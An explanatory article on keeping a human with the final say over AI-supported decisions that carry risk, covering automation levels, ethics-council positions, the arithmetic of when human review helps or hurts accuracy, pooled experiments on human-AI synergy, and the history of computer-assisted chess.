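# AI supports, the human decides: keeping a person in charge of decisions that carry risk

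## What the principle says and the case for it

A common rule for using artificial intelligence (AI) where mistakes can hurt people is that the AI may inform, rank or propose, but a person makes the final decision. Ethics councils and doctors' associations have endorsed versions of this rule for software that reads medical scans, scores welfare applicants or estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Engineers were already working out versions of it in the 1970s for robot arms on the sea floor. The rule is more disputed now because, as of late 2026, AI outperforms trained professionals on many of these decisions, so there needs to be a better reason than habit for leaving the final decision to a person.

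The rule matters most for uses of AI in which a wrong decision can seriously harm someone's health, liberty, income or safety.

### In the loop and on the loop

In decision support, a person receives the AI's output and then decides, whereas in automation the output takes effect without a person deciding. A person has the final say when they have both the right and the practical power to accept, change or reject the AI's proposal before it takes effect. A nurse may have a contractual right to overrule the software but lack the practical power to do so because there is only half a minute for each patient.

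Two stock phrases describe the person's role. With a human in the loop, no decision takes effect until a person has made or approved it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) describes a usage in which a human on the loop could step in but need not.

Diabetic retinopathy damages the retina in people with diabetes and can blind them. In screening, a model estimates from a photograph of the back of the eye whether the disease is present. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, recommend that a physician then review the finding to avoid false positives, and weigh it with what the patient reports and the results of a physical examination. The physician's role makes this decision support with a human in the loop, terms that have little to do with the software itself.

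A clinic could use the same model differently. The software could book a specialist appointment for every patient above a threshold score, while a doctor checks the list each evening and cancels the bookings that seem wrong. That doctor is on the loop. The clinic could also automate the process, sending patients their result and appointment straight from the camera with no doctor involved. The photograph, model and score are the same in each arrangement, but the effect of a doctor doing nothing changes. No referral goes out if the reviewing physician does nothing, whereas all of them go out if the doctor with the evening list does nothing.

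People use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. Kandikatla and Radeljić add "human in command" for ultimate authority over a system, even when it runs by itself. But their example is a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects an AI's warnings about risks in a clinical trial, which is hard to distinguish from being in the loop. Wilson and colleagues would drop the loop metaphor for decision systems. In a robot, sensors send information to a controller, which sends instructions back out to the motors, but a decision about a loan or a referral normally has no such return path. The phrase "in the loop" therefore leaves open what the person sees, when they can step in, and whether stepping in changes anything.

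### Levels and stages of automation

The best-known scale of these arrangements comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and nobody knew how to build a robot that could do one-off jobs down there alone, so operator and computer had to divide the work. The original table of levels ran to three pages. Condensed, the ten levels are:

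1. The computer gives no help, and the person does everything.
2. The computer lays out the full set of options.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto, then goes ahead.
7. It goes ahead and afterwards always informs the person.
8. It goes ahead and informs the person only on request.
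9. It goes ahead and informs the person only if its own program calls for that.
10. It decides and acts on everything, whatever the person wants.

"The AI supports, the human decides" covers levels 2 to 5. Levels 5 and 6 may look identical on screen, with the same suggestion and the same buttons, but if the person doesn't respond, the system carries out the suggestion at level 6 and not at level 5.

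A designer may automate one part of a job completely and leave another part alone, so a single number can't describe the whole system well. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits the job into four stages, each of which can have its own level: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. In the clinic with the reviewing physician, the camera gathers the information, the model analyses it and the physician chooses what to do. Software may then send the referral letter, because it only carries out the physician's choice. Under this scheme, the principle permits any level of automation in gathering and analysis, limits the choice to level 5, and allows software to act once a person has approved.

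The line between analysis and decision is less clear than it looks. Suppose the clinic, to save time, shows its physician only the photographs that the model graded as suspicious. The automation nominally stops at analysis, but no person decides anything about the patients whose photographs the physician never sees. The filter determines what happens to them, and anyone the model missed goes home untreated. Parasuraman and colleagues made the general point that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", and here it changes which cases a human judges.

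Shneiderman's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) raises a different objection to the ten-level scale, that it makes every gain in automation look like a loss of control. Shneiderman puts automation and control on separate axes and gives surgical robots as an example of high levels of both, since they are highly automated and let surgeons make more precise cuts in organs that are hard to reach. If that is right, the cap at level 5 limits who commits to a decision, but not how much work the machine does beforehand.

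### Who holds the principle, and in what words

The shortest statement of the principle is a line from 1979 that circulates as an IBM training slide: "A computer can never be held accountable, therefore a computer must never make a ..." *AI decision-making* (Bonderud, 2025), an article on IBM's website, credits the words to a training manual. The argument depends on an unstated premise, that only those who can answer for a decision may make it, and the ban covers every management decision, risky or not. Bonderud does not defend the argument as it stands, and answers "Maybe" when asking whether companies should use AI for management decisions.

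The German Ethics Council's *Humans and Machines* (2023), an opinion that followed a request from the president of the German parliament, gives a much fuller defence. The council reasons that to act is to do something on purpose and under one's own control, that software has no intentions, and that only people can therefore bear moral responsibility. It concludes that designers should build AI to "assist rather than supplant human decision-making", and that every technical process should end with a person who has the power to decide and the obligation to take responsibility. Its chair, Alena Buyx, was blunter in the press release, *Artificial intelligence must not diminish human flourishing* (2023): "AI must not be used to replace people." The headline of Euro Security's *We insist that people continue to have the last word* (2023) comes from another member, Armin Grunwald.

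The opinion is less absolute than these slogans. Where careful studies show that an AI application beats conventional treatment, the German Ethics Council wants all relevant patients to have it. The council also worries that a system meant to support decisions can end up making them, without anyone intending it, through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. At present, a public official who departs from the software's recommendation is likely to be questioned. As a possible remedy, the council asks whether officials who follow the recommendation should have to give reasons instead.

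American doctors' organizations use similar language. The American Medical Association prefers the term "augmented intelligence", to stress that the software assists clinicians. The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, holds that AI should complement physicians' judgment, not replace it. Neither group opposes using AI, and nor does the German council. But at the council's press conference, Buyx (2023), in *Pressekonferenz anlässlich der Veröffentlichung der Stellungnahme „Mensch und Maschine“*, argued that replacing doctors completely would endanger patients and that a shortage of staff does not justify it.

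A weaker version of the principle, one of the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, requires only that humans "choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". A hospital that deliberately automates its eye screening meets that standard. Conn (2017) interviewed experts about it for *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*, and they disagreed on how much more to require. The philosopher Patrick Lin thought the need for human control depends on the decision. John Havens, who ran an AI ethics initiative at the engineers' association IEEE, wanted humans in the loop until it could be shown that leaving them out does more good than harm. On his view, the principle would then no longer apply, though nobody can say in advance when that will be.

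### The argument, premise by premise

Supporters rarely set out the whole argument. It seems to need four premises:

1. The AI sometimes errs, and nobody can predict on which cases.
2. A competent person can spot enough of the errors.
3. That person is free to refuse what the AI proposes.
4. Someone must answer for the outcome, and a machine cannot.

From these it follows, more or less, that a person should have the final say in risk-bearing applications.

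In premise 1, the unpredictability of the errors matters as much as the errors themselves. If a clinic knew that its model failed only on blurred photographs, it could send those to a physician and automate the rest, but clinics usually do not know where their models fail. The German Ethics Council points out that even trained staff with complete access to an algorithm's code cannot fully follow the strategies it derives in training. A good record also may not last. Shneiderman cites Google Flu Trends, a system for predicting flu outbreaks, which did well at first but later failed because its programmers had not anticipated changes in search algorithms, user behaviour and society, and Google withdrew the website.

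What counts as "enough" in premise 2 depends on how often the AI is wrong and how often the reviewer wrongly overrides it. Suppose the AI gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong. A reviewer who catches and corrects half of those errors fixes 50 cases, but will also sometimes override a correct output, which adds an error. Review therefore reduces the total number of errors only if the reviewer wrongly overrides fewer than 50 of the 900 correct outputs, or about one in 18. If the AI improves until it gets only 10 of the 1,000 cases wrong, catching half fixes five cases, and the reviewer must wrongly override fewer than five of the 990 correct outputs, or one in 198. In general, review helps only when *e* × *c* is larger than (1 − *e*) × *f*, where *e* is the AI's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, and *f* is the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer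 wrongly overrides.

So premise 2 gets harder to satisfy as AI improves, even if the reviewer's skill stays the same, and that skill may decline. Havens told Conn that the most dangerous arrangement is one in which people are told that the system works 99% of the time and that they should just sit there. Researchers have pooled more than a hundred experiments that test whether people satisfy the premise in practice.

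At the council's press conference, Judith Simon, who chaired its working group, observed that even if software gives a 99% chance that someone will commit a crime, nobody can know that the person in front of them is not in the remaining 1%. This is a good reason to distrust confident predictions about individuals and to give people a hearing and a way to object. It is a weaker reason to prefer a human's prediction to a machine's, because a human judge cannot know this either.

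Premise 3 fails more often than one would expect from an organisation chart, because refusing takes time, authority and some knowledge of what the system is doing. Shneiderman describes how the designers of the Boeing 737 MAX believed that its automatic control system could not fail. Boeing left the system out of the user manual, and the pilots had undisputed authority to fly the aircraft but no training in switching to manual override. Kandikatla and Radeljić ask that reviewers have the independence to challenge an AI's output, but concede that this review causes delay, which may itself cause harm in a medical emergency.

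The first three premises concern accuracy, so a better model can undermine them. Premise 4, that someone must answer for the outcome, holds however much the technology improves. But it proves less than supporters of the principle tend to want. A hospital director who tests a system, installs it and accepts liability for its results is answering for the outcome, even though no doctor approves individual cases. Premise 4 shows that a person must decide each case only if answering for a decision requires having made it, and that claim is much more contestable. Whether the right person gets blamed even when a human does decide is a separate dispute.

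### Necessary or sufficient

People discussing the principle tend to conflate two claims. The first is that a human final say is necessary, so no AI output should take effect in an application that carries risk unless a person has decided. The second is that a human final say is sufficient, so using AI in such an application is acceptable once a person has it. A hospital lawyer who asks only whether there is a doctor in the loop relies on the first claim when rejecting a product and on the second when approving one.

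Different evidence bears on each claim. Necessity is hard to defend where a person would only get in the way. Shneiderman lists airbags, anti-lock brakes, pacemakers and implantable defibrillators. Lives depend on these devices, and they must act before anyone could approve. A defender can reply that people did decide earlier, when engineers set the trigger and regulators passed the design. That is true, but it falls back on the Asilomar version, which would also permit the fully automated eye clinic. A more serious challenge comes from uses where there is plenty of time for review but review makes results worse, which will happen whenever the arithmetic above goes against the reviewer.

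It is hard to argue that having a person involved is sufficient when that person makes no difference. Wilson and colleagues use the term "humanwashing", by analogy with "greenwashing", for when sellers and commentators mention a human in the loop to make a system look good but don't say what the human does. They draw on a 2022 article by Ben Green, who argues that human oversight policies let public agencies adopt flawed algorithms and shirk accountability for the harm. Adding a token human can even bring a legal advantage, since some European data-protection rights apply only to solely automated decisions.

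The claim that a human decision-maker is sufficient looks much harder to defend than the claim that one is necessary, and the more careful supporters do not make it. The German Ethics Council, for example, asks for testing, certification and access to the basis of a decision in addition to a responsible person. The necessity claim is the one worth debating, and it may hold for some applications that carry risk but not for others.

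### Four familiar examples

Supporters often point to uses of AI in which the arrangement plainly works. Four come up again and again.

| Example | Cost of an error | Ease of checking | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning robot that a person guides | Usually low: a missed patch, a broken vase | Easy: look at the floor | The software for most moves, the person for the cases it hands over |
| Recommendation of a film, book or restaurant | Usually low: a dull evening | Easy for what the user tries, hard for what the list left out | The user |
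| Chess player who consults a chess program | Low: a lost game | Hard: the program plays better than the player | The player |
| Expert who checks an AI's answer against its sources | Anything from trivial to very high | Moderate: possible, but it takes time and skill | The expert |

Mistakes with the robot, the film and the chess game do little harm, so people put up with them and mostly nobody counts them. A viewer who sits through several bad suggestions comes back for another. The success of these arrangements shows that people find them useful and like being in charge, but by itself it is little evidence of whether anyone would catch an error that mattered. The checks people use in these cases also don't carry over well to riskier decisions. Anyone can see at a glance whether a floor is clean, while a physician who accepts a wrong all-clear may not find out for years.

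Shneiderman similarly ranks applications from recommendations, through "consequential" uses in medicine, law and finance, up to life-critical systems such as aircraft. Even recommendations can do serious harm, because people who manipulate them can shift elections and attitudes to vaccination, and many minor errors may add up to a serious one. In the middle range, a doctor or lawyer often has time to reflect on a recommendation, consult a colleague or look into the reasons for it. The expert with the sources works in this range, so this example is the most informative of the four for uses that carry risk.

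### Petrov and the false alarm

The favourite illustration of the principle is an extreme case from 1983, when Soviet early-warning computers reported five incoming American nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the air defence forces, judged that a real attack was unlikely, partly because five was such a small number. The system had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for missile launches. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Justifying Human Involvement in the AI Decision-Making Loop*, Petrov had to choose whether to authorise retaliation. In the more usual account, his job was to report the alarm to superiors, who would then decide. If so, Petrov averted the danger when he analysed the alarm, without having the final say over retaliation.

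Either way, the case shows that a person can do what premise 2 requires. Petrov knew roughly what a first strike ought to look like, which the computers did not take into account, and he used that knowledge to reject an alarm under extreme pressure. But he may not have acted only because he thought the alarm was false. According to the same account, he also did not want to complete the destruction of the planet, even if the attack was real. Many people will admire that motive, but it would also have been a reason to disobey a correct warning.

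One case cannot show how often people manage this. MIT Sloan Management Review itself warns against extrapolating from a "sample size of one", and adds that nobody knows how many times warning systems worked well and raised no false alarm. No American missiles ever came, so an officer who dismissed every alarm without looking at it would also have had a perfect record. Distinguishing good judgment from a habit of disbelief also requires cases in which the machine was right and the person had the chance to overrule it.

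## When a human with the final say reduces errors

A person with the final say reduces errors only if the wrong proposals they correct outnumber the right ones they spoil, which is the inequality for premise 2. Rewriting it as a formula for accuracy shows how large the gain or loss is, and how the same reviewer can raise accuracy with a mediocre AI but lower it with a very good one.

### The accuracy of a proposal that a person can overrule

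Take a decision with two options, such as whether to refer a patient to an eye specialist. The AI proposes one option, and a person accepts it or switches to the other. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *d* the share of its wrong proposals that the person corrects, and *f* the share of its right proposals that the person spoils by switching. (In the earlier inequality, *e* was 1 − *a* and *c* was *d*.)

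The final decision is right if the AI is right and the person leaves its proposal alone, which happens in *a*(1 − *f*) of cases. It is also right if the AI is wrong and the person corrects it, which happens in (1 − *a*)*d* of cases. The accuracy of the joint decision, *J*, is the sum:

*J* = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*d*

The person improves on the AI when *J* is larger than *a*. Subtracting *a* from both sides gives (1 − *a*)*d* > *af*, the earlier inequality in new symbols, which rearranges to:

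*d*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

The left side is how many times more likely the person is to overrule a wrong proposal than a right one. The right side is the number of right proposals for every wrong one, which is 9 for an AI that is 90% accurate and 99 for one that is 99% accurate. For someone who overrules at random, the left side is 1, so they reduce the accuracy of any AI that is right more than half the time.

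Suppose a reviewer corrects half of the AI's errors and spoils 4% of its right answers, a ratio of 12.5.

| Out of 1,000 cases | AI is 90% accurate | AI is 99% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | 900 | 990 |
| Person spoils 4% of these | 36 | about 40 |
| AI is wrong | 100 | 10 |
| Person corrects half of these | 50 | 5 |
| Right after review | 914 | about 955 |

With the same skill, the reviewer raises the first AI's accuracy from 90% to 91.4% but lowers the second's from 99% to about 95.5%. The break-even point is an AI accuracy of *d*/(*d* + *f*), here about 92.6%. Even if the AI never erred, this reviewer would still make 4% of its answers wrong, so their combined accuracy can't exceed 96%.

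Real reviewers would probably change their behaviour as the AI improved, but deferring to it more often wouldn't necessarily mean fewer errors. If the reviewer spoiled only 0.4% of right answers and corrected only a tenth of wrong ones, the ratio would double to 25, still far below the 99 needed to break even. Accuracy would be 98.7%, slightly worse than the AI's own.

An organisation can learn little about whether human review reduces errors by counting overrides. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and that people follow two-thirds of the time. Every decision is right if people overrule the AI only when it is wrong, but just a third are right if they overrule it only when it is right.

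The share of overrides that are right is a more useful figure. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* that when the AI is more accurate than the person, the combination is more accurate than either alone if and only if most overrides are right, provided that the person never abandons an answer on which the two already agreed. This restates the inequality above. In the worked example, 50 of 86 overrides are right with the weaker AI, but only five of about 45 with the stronger one.

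Campagner and colleagues also reanalysed seven clinical studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then decided. Their published counts are enough to work out *d* and *f* for each:

| Task | Clinician alone | AI alone | *d* | *f* | *d*/*f* | Ratio needed | Clinician with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 66% | 20% | 3.3 | 4.1 | 77% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 29% | 17% | 1.6 | 2.3 | 66% |
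| Bleeding risk, colonoscopy video | 73% | 83% | 49% | 16% | 3.0 | 5.0 | 78% |
| Inflammation, capsule endoscopy | 78% | 81% | 39% | 10% | 4.0 | 4.2 | 80% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 86% | 11% | 7.7 | 3.5 | 88% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 63% | 10% | 6.1 | 4.0 | 84% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 42% | 5.5% | 7.6 | 2.7 | 80% |

The radiologists reading knee scans got two-thirds of the AI's errors right, a much higher rate than the endoscopists looking at colorectal lesions. But the radiologists also overruled the AI on a fifth of the cases it got right, so they were less accurate overall than the AI, while the endoscopists were much more accurate than theirs. A hospital that measured only how many AI errors its staff caught would have drawn the wrong conclusion about both groups.

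In all four tasks where the AI did better than the clinicians, giving the clinicians the final say produced worse results than the AI alone. In the three where the clinicians did slightly better, the combination outperformed both. Five of the seven studies used simulated AI advice. The two that used real systems, for spinal X-rays and colorectal lesions, produced the largest gains, which is mildly encouraging. But no AI in the table was more than 83% accurate, so the clinicians never needed a ratio much above 5.

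### When some errors cost more than others

So far we have counted every error the same, but errors are rarely equally harmful in decisions that carry risk. Missing an eye disease can leave a patient blind, while an unnecessary referral leads to an extra appointment and some worry. To account for this, we can multiply the left side of (1 − *a*)*d* > *af* by the average harm of the errors the person removes, and the right side by the average harm of the errors the person adds.

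With the 99% accurate AI, the reviewer removes five errors and adds about 40, so review reduces total harm only if the removed errors are, on average, more than about eight times as harmful as the added ones. That is plausible for eye screening if the physician finds disease the AI missed in five patients and sends 40 healthy people to a specialist. Review would then make screening safer even though it lowers accuracy from 99% to 95.5%.

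The conclusion reverses if the physician tends to dismiss the AI's warnings. The physician then misses more disease, and the accuracy figures understate the loss. A hospital therefore needs to count misses and false alarms separately. It also has to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one miss, which is a value judgment. People who agree on every number may still disagree, for example, about how to weigh detaining someone harmless against releasing someone who goes on to attack a stranger.

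Review also takes time and money. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), which concerns software that extracts data from financial documents, includes this cost. Let *q* be the probability that an output is right, *L* the loss from an error, *k* the cost of a review, and *r* the chance that an error remains afterwards. Accepting the output costs (1 − *q*)*L* on average and reviewing it costs *k* + *rL*, so review is worthwhile only when:

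*q* < 1 − *r* − *k*/*L*

Suppose a review costs $5 and leaves 2% of outputs wrong. If an error costs $100, a person should check every output that has less than a 93% chance of being right. If an error costs $10,000, the threshold rises to almost 98%, and if it costs $5, nobody should check anything. The threshold never passes 98%, because above that the output is more reliable than the reviewer. High stakes alone therefore don't justify a human check. But this rule treats every error as equally serious, so it doesn't apply to a physician whose review prevents a few dangerous errors but introduces many mild ones.

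### Augmentation and synergy

Researchers call it augmentation when a person does better with AI than alone, and synergy when the person and the AI together do better than either does alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers an experiment in which participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55% of the time alone and 69% of the time with an AI's predictions, a large augmentation. But the AI alone was right 73% of the time, so there was no synergy, and accuracy was four percentage points lower with participants having the final say than with the AI alone. The same researchers also had participants identify birds, with an AI that was again 73% accurate. Participants were right 81% of the time alone and 90% of the time with the AI, which is both augmentation and synergy.

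A company that sells decision support can truthfully advertise the hotel result as a 14-point improvement. A manager can use that figure to decide whether to give staff the software, but deciding whether staff should be able to overrule it requires comparing staff who use the AI with the AI alone. When the AI outperforms people working alone, synergy means that the two together outperform the AI.

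Augmentation, meaning improvement over the unaided human, can still be the right measure. If the law requires a physician to decide, the AI cannot be used alone, so the useful comparison is with an unaided physician. But the reason for choosing that comparison is then the legal requirement, and augmentation does not show that the requirement improves accuracy.

### What the pooled experiments found

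Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments reported results for people alone, AI alone and the two together, and yielded 370 comparisons. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the analysis comes close to a direct test of "the AI supports, the human decides".

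The experiments measured success in different ways. To compare them, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result into Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores), with a small correction for small samples. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a 5-point difference is a *g* of 0.5. A *g* of 0.5 might mean either two or 20 extra correct diagnoses per hundred patients, so the measure is awkward for planning.

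On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone. This gain, called augmentation, was 0.64 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would outscore about 74% of people without it. But the combination did worse on average than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. This difference, called synergy, was −0.23 standard deviations (interval −0.39 to −0.07).

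This average combines two opposite results. Synergy was +0.46 when people alone were stronger than the AI and −0.54 when the AI was stronger. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Malone suggests that people who are better at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI. The hotel and bird experiments fit this explanation. The AI was equally accurate in both, so participants needed the same ratio of good to bad overrides (about 2.7) to improve on it, but they reached that ratio only on the task they were good at.

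Synergy also varied with the type of task. It was −0.27 for decisions among fixed options and +0.19 for creating things such as text or images, though the second figure came from only 34 effects and was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Applications that carry risk mostly involve decisions, so the optimistic reports about people writing with AI don't easily apply to them.

Most of those experiments used older predictive models. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, using an almost entirely different set of studies. AI agents searched for studies, screened them and extracted the data. By October 26, 2026, they had reduced 15,495 records to 420 papers with 1,955 effects.

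| | 2024 analysis | *AutoAnalysis*, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI studied | Mostly older predictive models | Generative AI |
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Augmentation (*g*) | 0.64, from 370 effects | 0.53, from 1,955 effects |
| Synergy (*g*) | −0.23, from 370 effects | −0.35, from 171 effects |

The synergy figure in *AutoAnalysis* rests on only 171 effects from 54 experiments, far fewer than the headline total, because only those included a test of the AI alone. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed eight outlying experiments, the loss shrank from −0.35 to −0.20 but remained statistically significant. Smaller experiments also tended to report larger augmentation, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. The three researchers checked only 30 sampled papers at each stage of the AI agents' work, which they describe as a sanity check.

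The results also vary widely around the averages. *I*², the share of the variation between results that reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, was above 92% for both yardsticks in both analyses. The pooled figures combine results from doctors, students and online workers, and measures of accuracy, speed and creative quality. A hospital therefore can't use them to predict its own result. The only safe way to find out is to test staff alone, the AI alone and the two together on the hospital's own cases.

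The two analyses differ on one practical point, whether it helps for the AI to explain its output. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis but were associated with greater augmentation in *AutoAnalysis*. Both analyses found better average results where people and AI handled separate parts of a task. In the 2024 analysis, however, only three experiments had divided the work in advance, and the result could have been due to chance. In *AutoAnalysis*, the association was statistically significant, but the experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

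Despite these weaknesses, two nearly separate bodies of research support the same conclusion. AI usually helps people, but when they have the final say over an AI that outperforms them, they usually lose some of its advantage.

### Why it matters that people and AI fail on different cases

A second opinion does not help when both parties are wrong. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical hospital that compares a clinician and a language model on 1,000 cases. The clinician alone is wrong on 80, the model alone on 60, and both on 15.

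The two therefore disagree on 140 cases. If the clinician settled all of these correctly, 15 errors would remain. If the clinician always insisted, 95 would remain, compared with 75 if the clinician always deferred to the model. The errors they share limit how accurate the pair can be, and how close they get to that limit depends on how well the clinician settles disagreements.

If the errors were independent, both would be wrong on only about seven cases (9.5% of 7.5% of 1,000). The hospital should expect more, because some cases are hard for everyone. Amoei and colleagues cite a 1986 software experiment in which 27 separately written versions of a program failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have by chance. They also note that the tumours radiologists struggle to diagnose on mammograms are hard for AI too.

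Settling disagreements is also difficult in practice. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared people recruited online with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on 1,586 questions that included science problems, fact-checking and spotting deception. The people were right and the AI was wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so always choosing the correct answer when only one of them had it would have added almost nine points to the AI's accuracy of 68.9%. Software that chose the more confident party added 0.4 points, largely because the model was about as confident when wrong as when right. Specialists might have correctly answered more of the questions the AI got wrong, but the software would still have needed a way to identify those questions.

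People who settle disagreements themselves may instead count the same evidence twice. A physician may see a worrying blood test and an AI warning and treat them as two reasons for concern, even though the AI relied on the same test. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models this double-counting. If the overlap in evidence is moderate, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, a better one improves them, and a very good one does better alone. If the overlap is large, there is no level of AI quality at which the two should work together. These results come from a mathematical model, which assumes that people don't get better at using AI as the AI improves.

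### Mixed groups that beat both

The best-known case of people and AI together outperforming either alone comes from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) used 2,133 written case descriptions with known diagnoses and 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses that physicians had made from them. They gave the same descriptions to five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and asked each for its five most likely diagnoses.

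A computer then pooled the answers. It matched different names for the same disease, scored each diagnosis by its place on each list (1 for first, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on), and weighted each source by its accuracy on other cases. Four of the five models did better than the average physician, and all five combined outperformed 85% of physicians. Adding one physician's list to any single model's still improved the result.

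Physicians could help because their errors only partly overlapped with the models'. Depending on the model, the right diagnosis was missing from its list in 34% to 54% of cases, and an individual physician listed it in 30% to 38% of those. The errors were not independent, since physicians listed the right diagnosis in about 51% of all cases and did noticeably worse on the cases the models missed.

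It also helped that there are tens of thousands of possible disorders. Two parties who are both wrong will usually name different ones, so votes for wrong answers are spread out while votes for the right one add up. This advantage is much weaker for a choice between "refer" and "don't refer", because everyone who errs votes for the same wrong answer.

No physician in this study had the final say, or even saw what the models had proposed. The study is good evidence for combining separate judgments, but much weaker evidence for letting a person accept or reject an AI's answer. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, and adding a physician helped the best of them least. Zöller and colleagues think the gains are probably an upper limit for real clinics, because editors may have chosen the cases for their educational interest. The study also leaves open whether better diagnoses would lead to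 better treatment, according to *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, a summary for the public from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development.

A related design keeps people in charge without showing them the AI's answer. In a "hybrid confirmation tree", a person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, the decision stands. If not, a second person breaks the tie. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) simulated this design using ten existing datasets, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to predicting rearrest. It compared the design with the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice and decides.

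People who saw advice that contradicted them mostly stuck to their own view. They adopted the advice in 34% of the cases where it was right and rejected it in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. In the formula, *d* was roughly 0.45 and *f* roughly 0.18, a ratio of 2.5. The AI was right 77% of the time, so people needed a ratio of about 3.3 to improve on it.

The confirmation tree was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people AI advice. Tiebreakers sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right, but also in about half of those where it was wrong. On these averages, the tree is about as accurate as the AI alone. It recovers the accuracy people lose by overruling good advice, but it needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

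### Conversation and one-way advice

The most optimistic recent evidence comes from a study in which people could talk to the AI. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed 11,008 answers by 667 people to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Participants first answered three questions alone, then worked with either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B. People alone were right 55.5% of the time, GPT-4o alone 71% and Llama alone 39%.

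People's accuracy rose by an estimated 16 percentage points when they worked with Llama and by 24 when they worked with GPT-4o. This gain is augmentation as defined above, because it is measured against people working alone, though Riedl and Weidmann call it synergy. People with GPT-4o also did better than GPT-4o alone, which is synergy in the stricter sense. They improved even on questions that the AI couldn't solve alone, so they weren't only copying its answers.

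Skill at answering the questions and skill at working with the AI were partly separate, with a correlation of only 0.34. If this holds for professional work, a hospital's best diagnosticians may not be the best people to supervise its AI. People did better with the AI if their messages showed that they were considering what information the AI had and what they needed to tell it. Riedl and Weidmann caution that they did not test what caused this link.

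They then applied the same method to data that Bansal and colleagues published in 2021. In those experiments, 1,621 people received an AI's recommendation with an explanation but could not ask it questions. The gains came almost entirely from accepting the AI's answer when it was right. On every question the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it.

Conversation may therefore be what lets people catch errors, though the two datasets also differ in their tasks, participants and AI systems. The chatbot participants used models that are now old to answer test questions, were paid ten cents per correct answer, and made no decisions that affected anyone's health. Most decision support in hospitals, courts and welfare offices still consists of a score or a flag, so the person who must approve it is in a position closer to that of Bansal's participants.

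## Chess and medicine: what a human adds when the machine is stronger

Within about twenty years, chess computers went from slightly weaker than the best human players to far stronger than any of them. Chess therefore offers an unusually complete record of what happens to the human half of a team as the machine improves. People on both sides of the argument about medicine cite it, because amateurs with computers once beat grandmasters, but the amateurs' help later stopped improving the computers' play.

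### From Deep Blue to engines that play alone

IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½–2½ in May 1997, a year after losing to him 4–2. Kasparov then promoted "advanced chess", in which each player may consult a chess program, or engine, before choosing a move. In the first such match, in León, Spain, in June 1998, Kasparov and Veselin Topalov drew 3–3. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers.

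Kasparov explained the difference in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, a 2010 essay for the New York Review of Books. The engines cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics and kept both players from blundering, so the players could concentrate on strategy. Engines of that period were weak at long-range planning because they could search only a limited number of moves ahead.

In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any combination of people and computers. The entrants included a chess supercomputer called Hydra and grandmasters working with engines. The winners, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, were American amateurs who ran several engines on three computers. Neither played well enough to judge an engine's move on its merits, so they compared the engines with each other, learned which to trust in which kind of position, and decided which moves to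 search longer while their clock ran. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good process could beat a strong player with a machine and a worse process.

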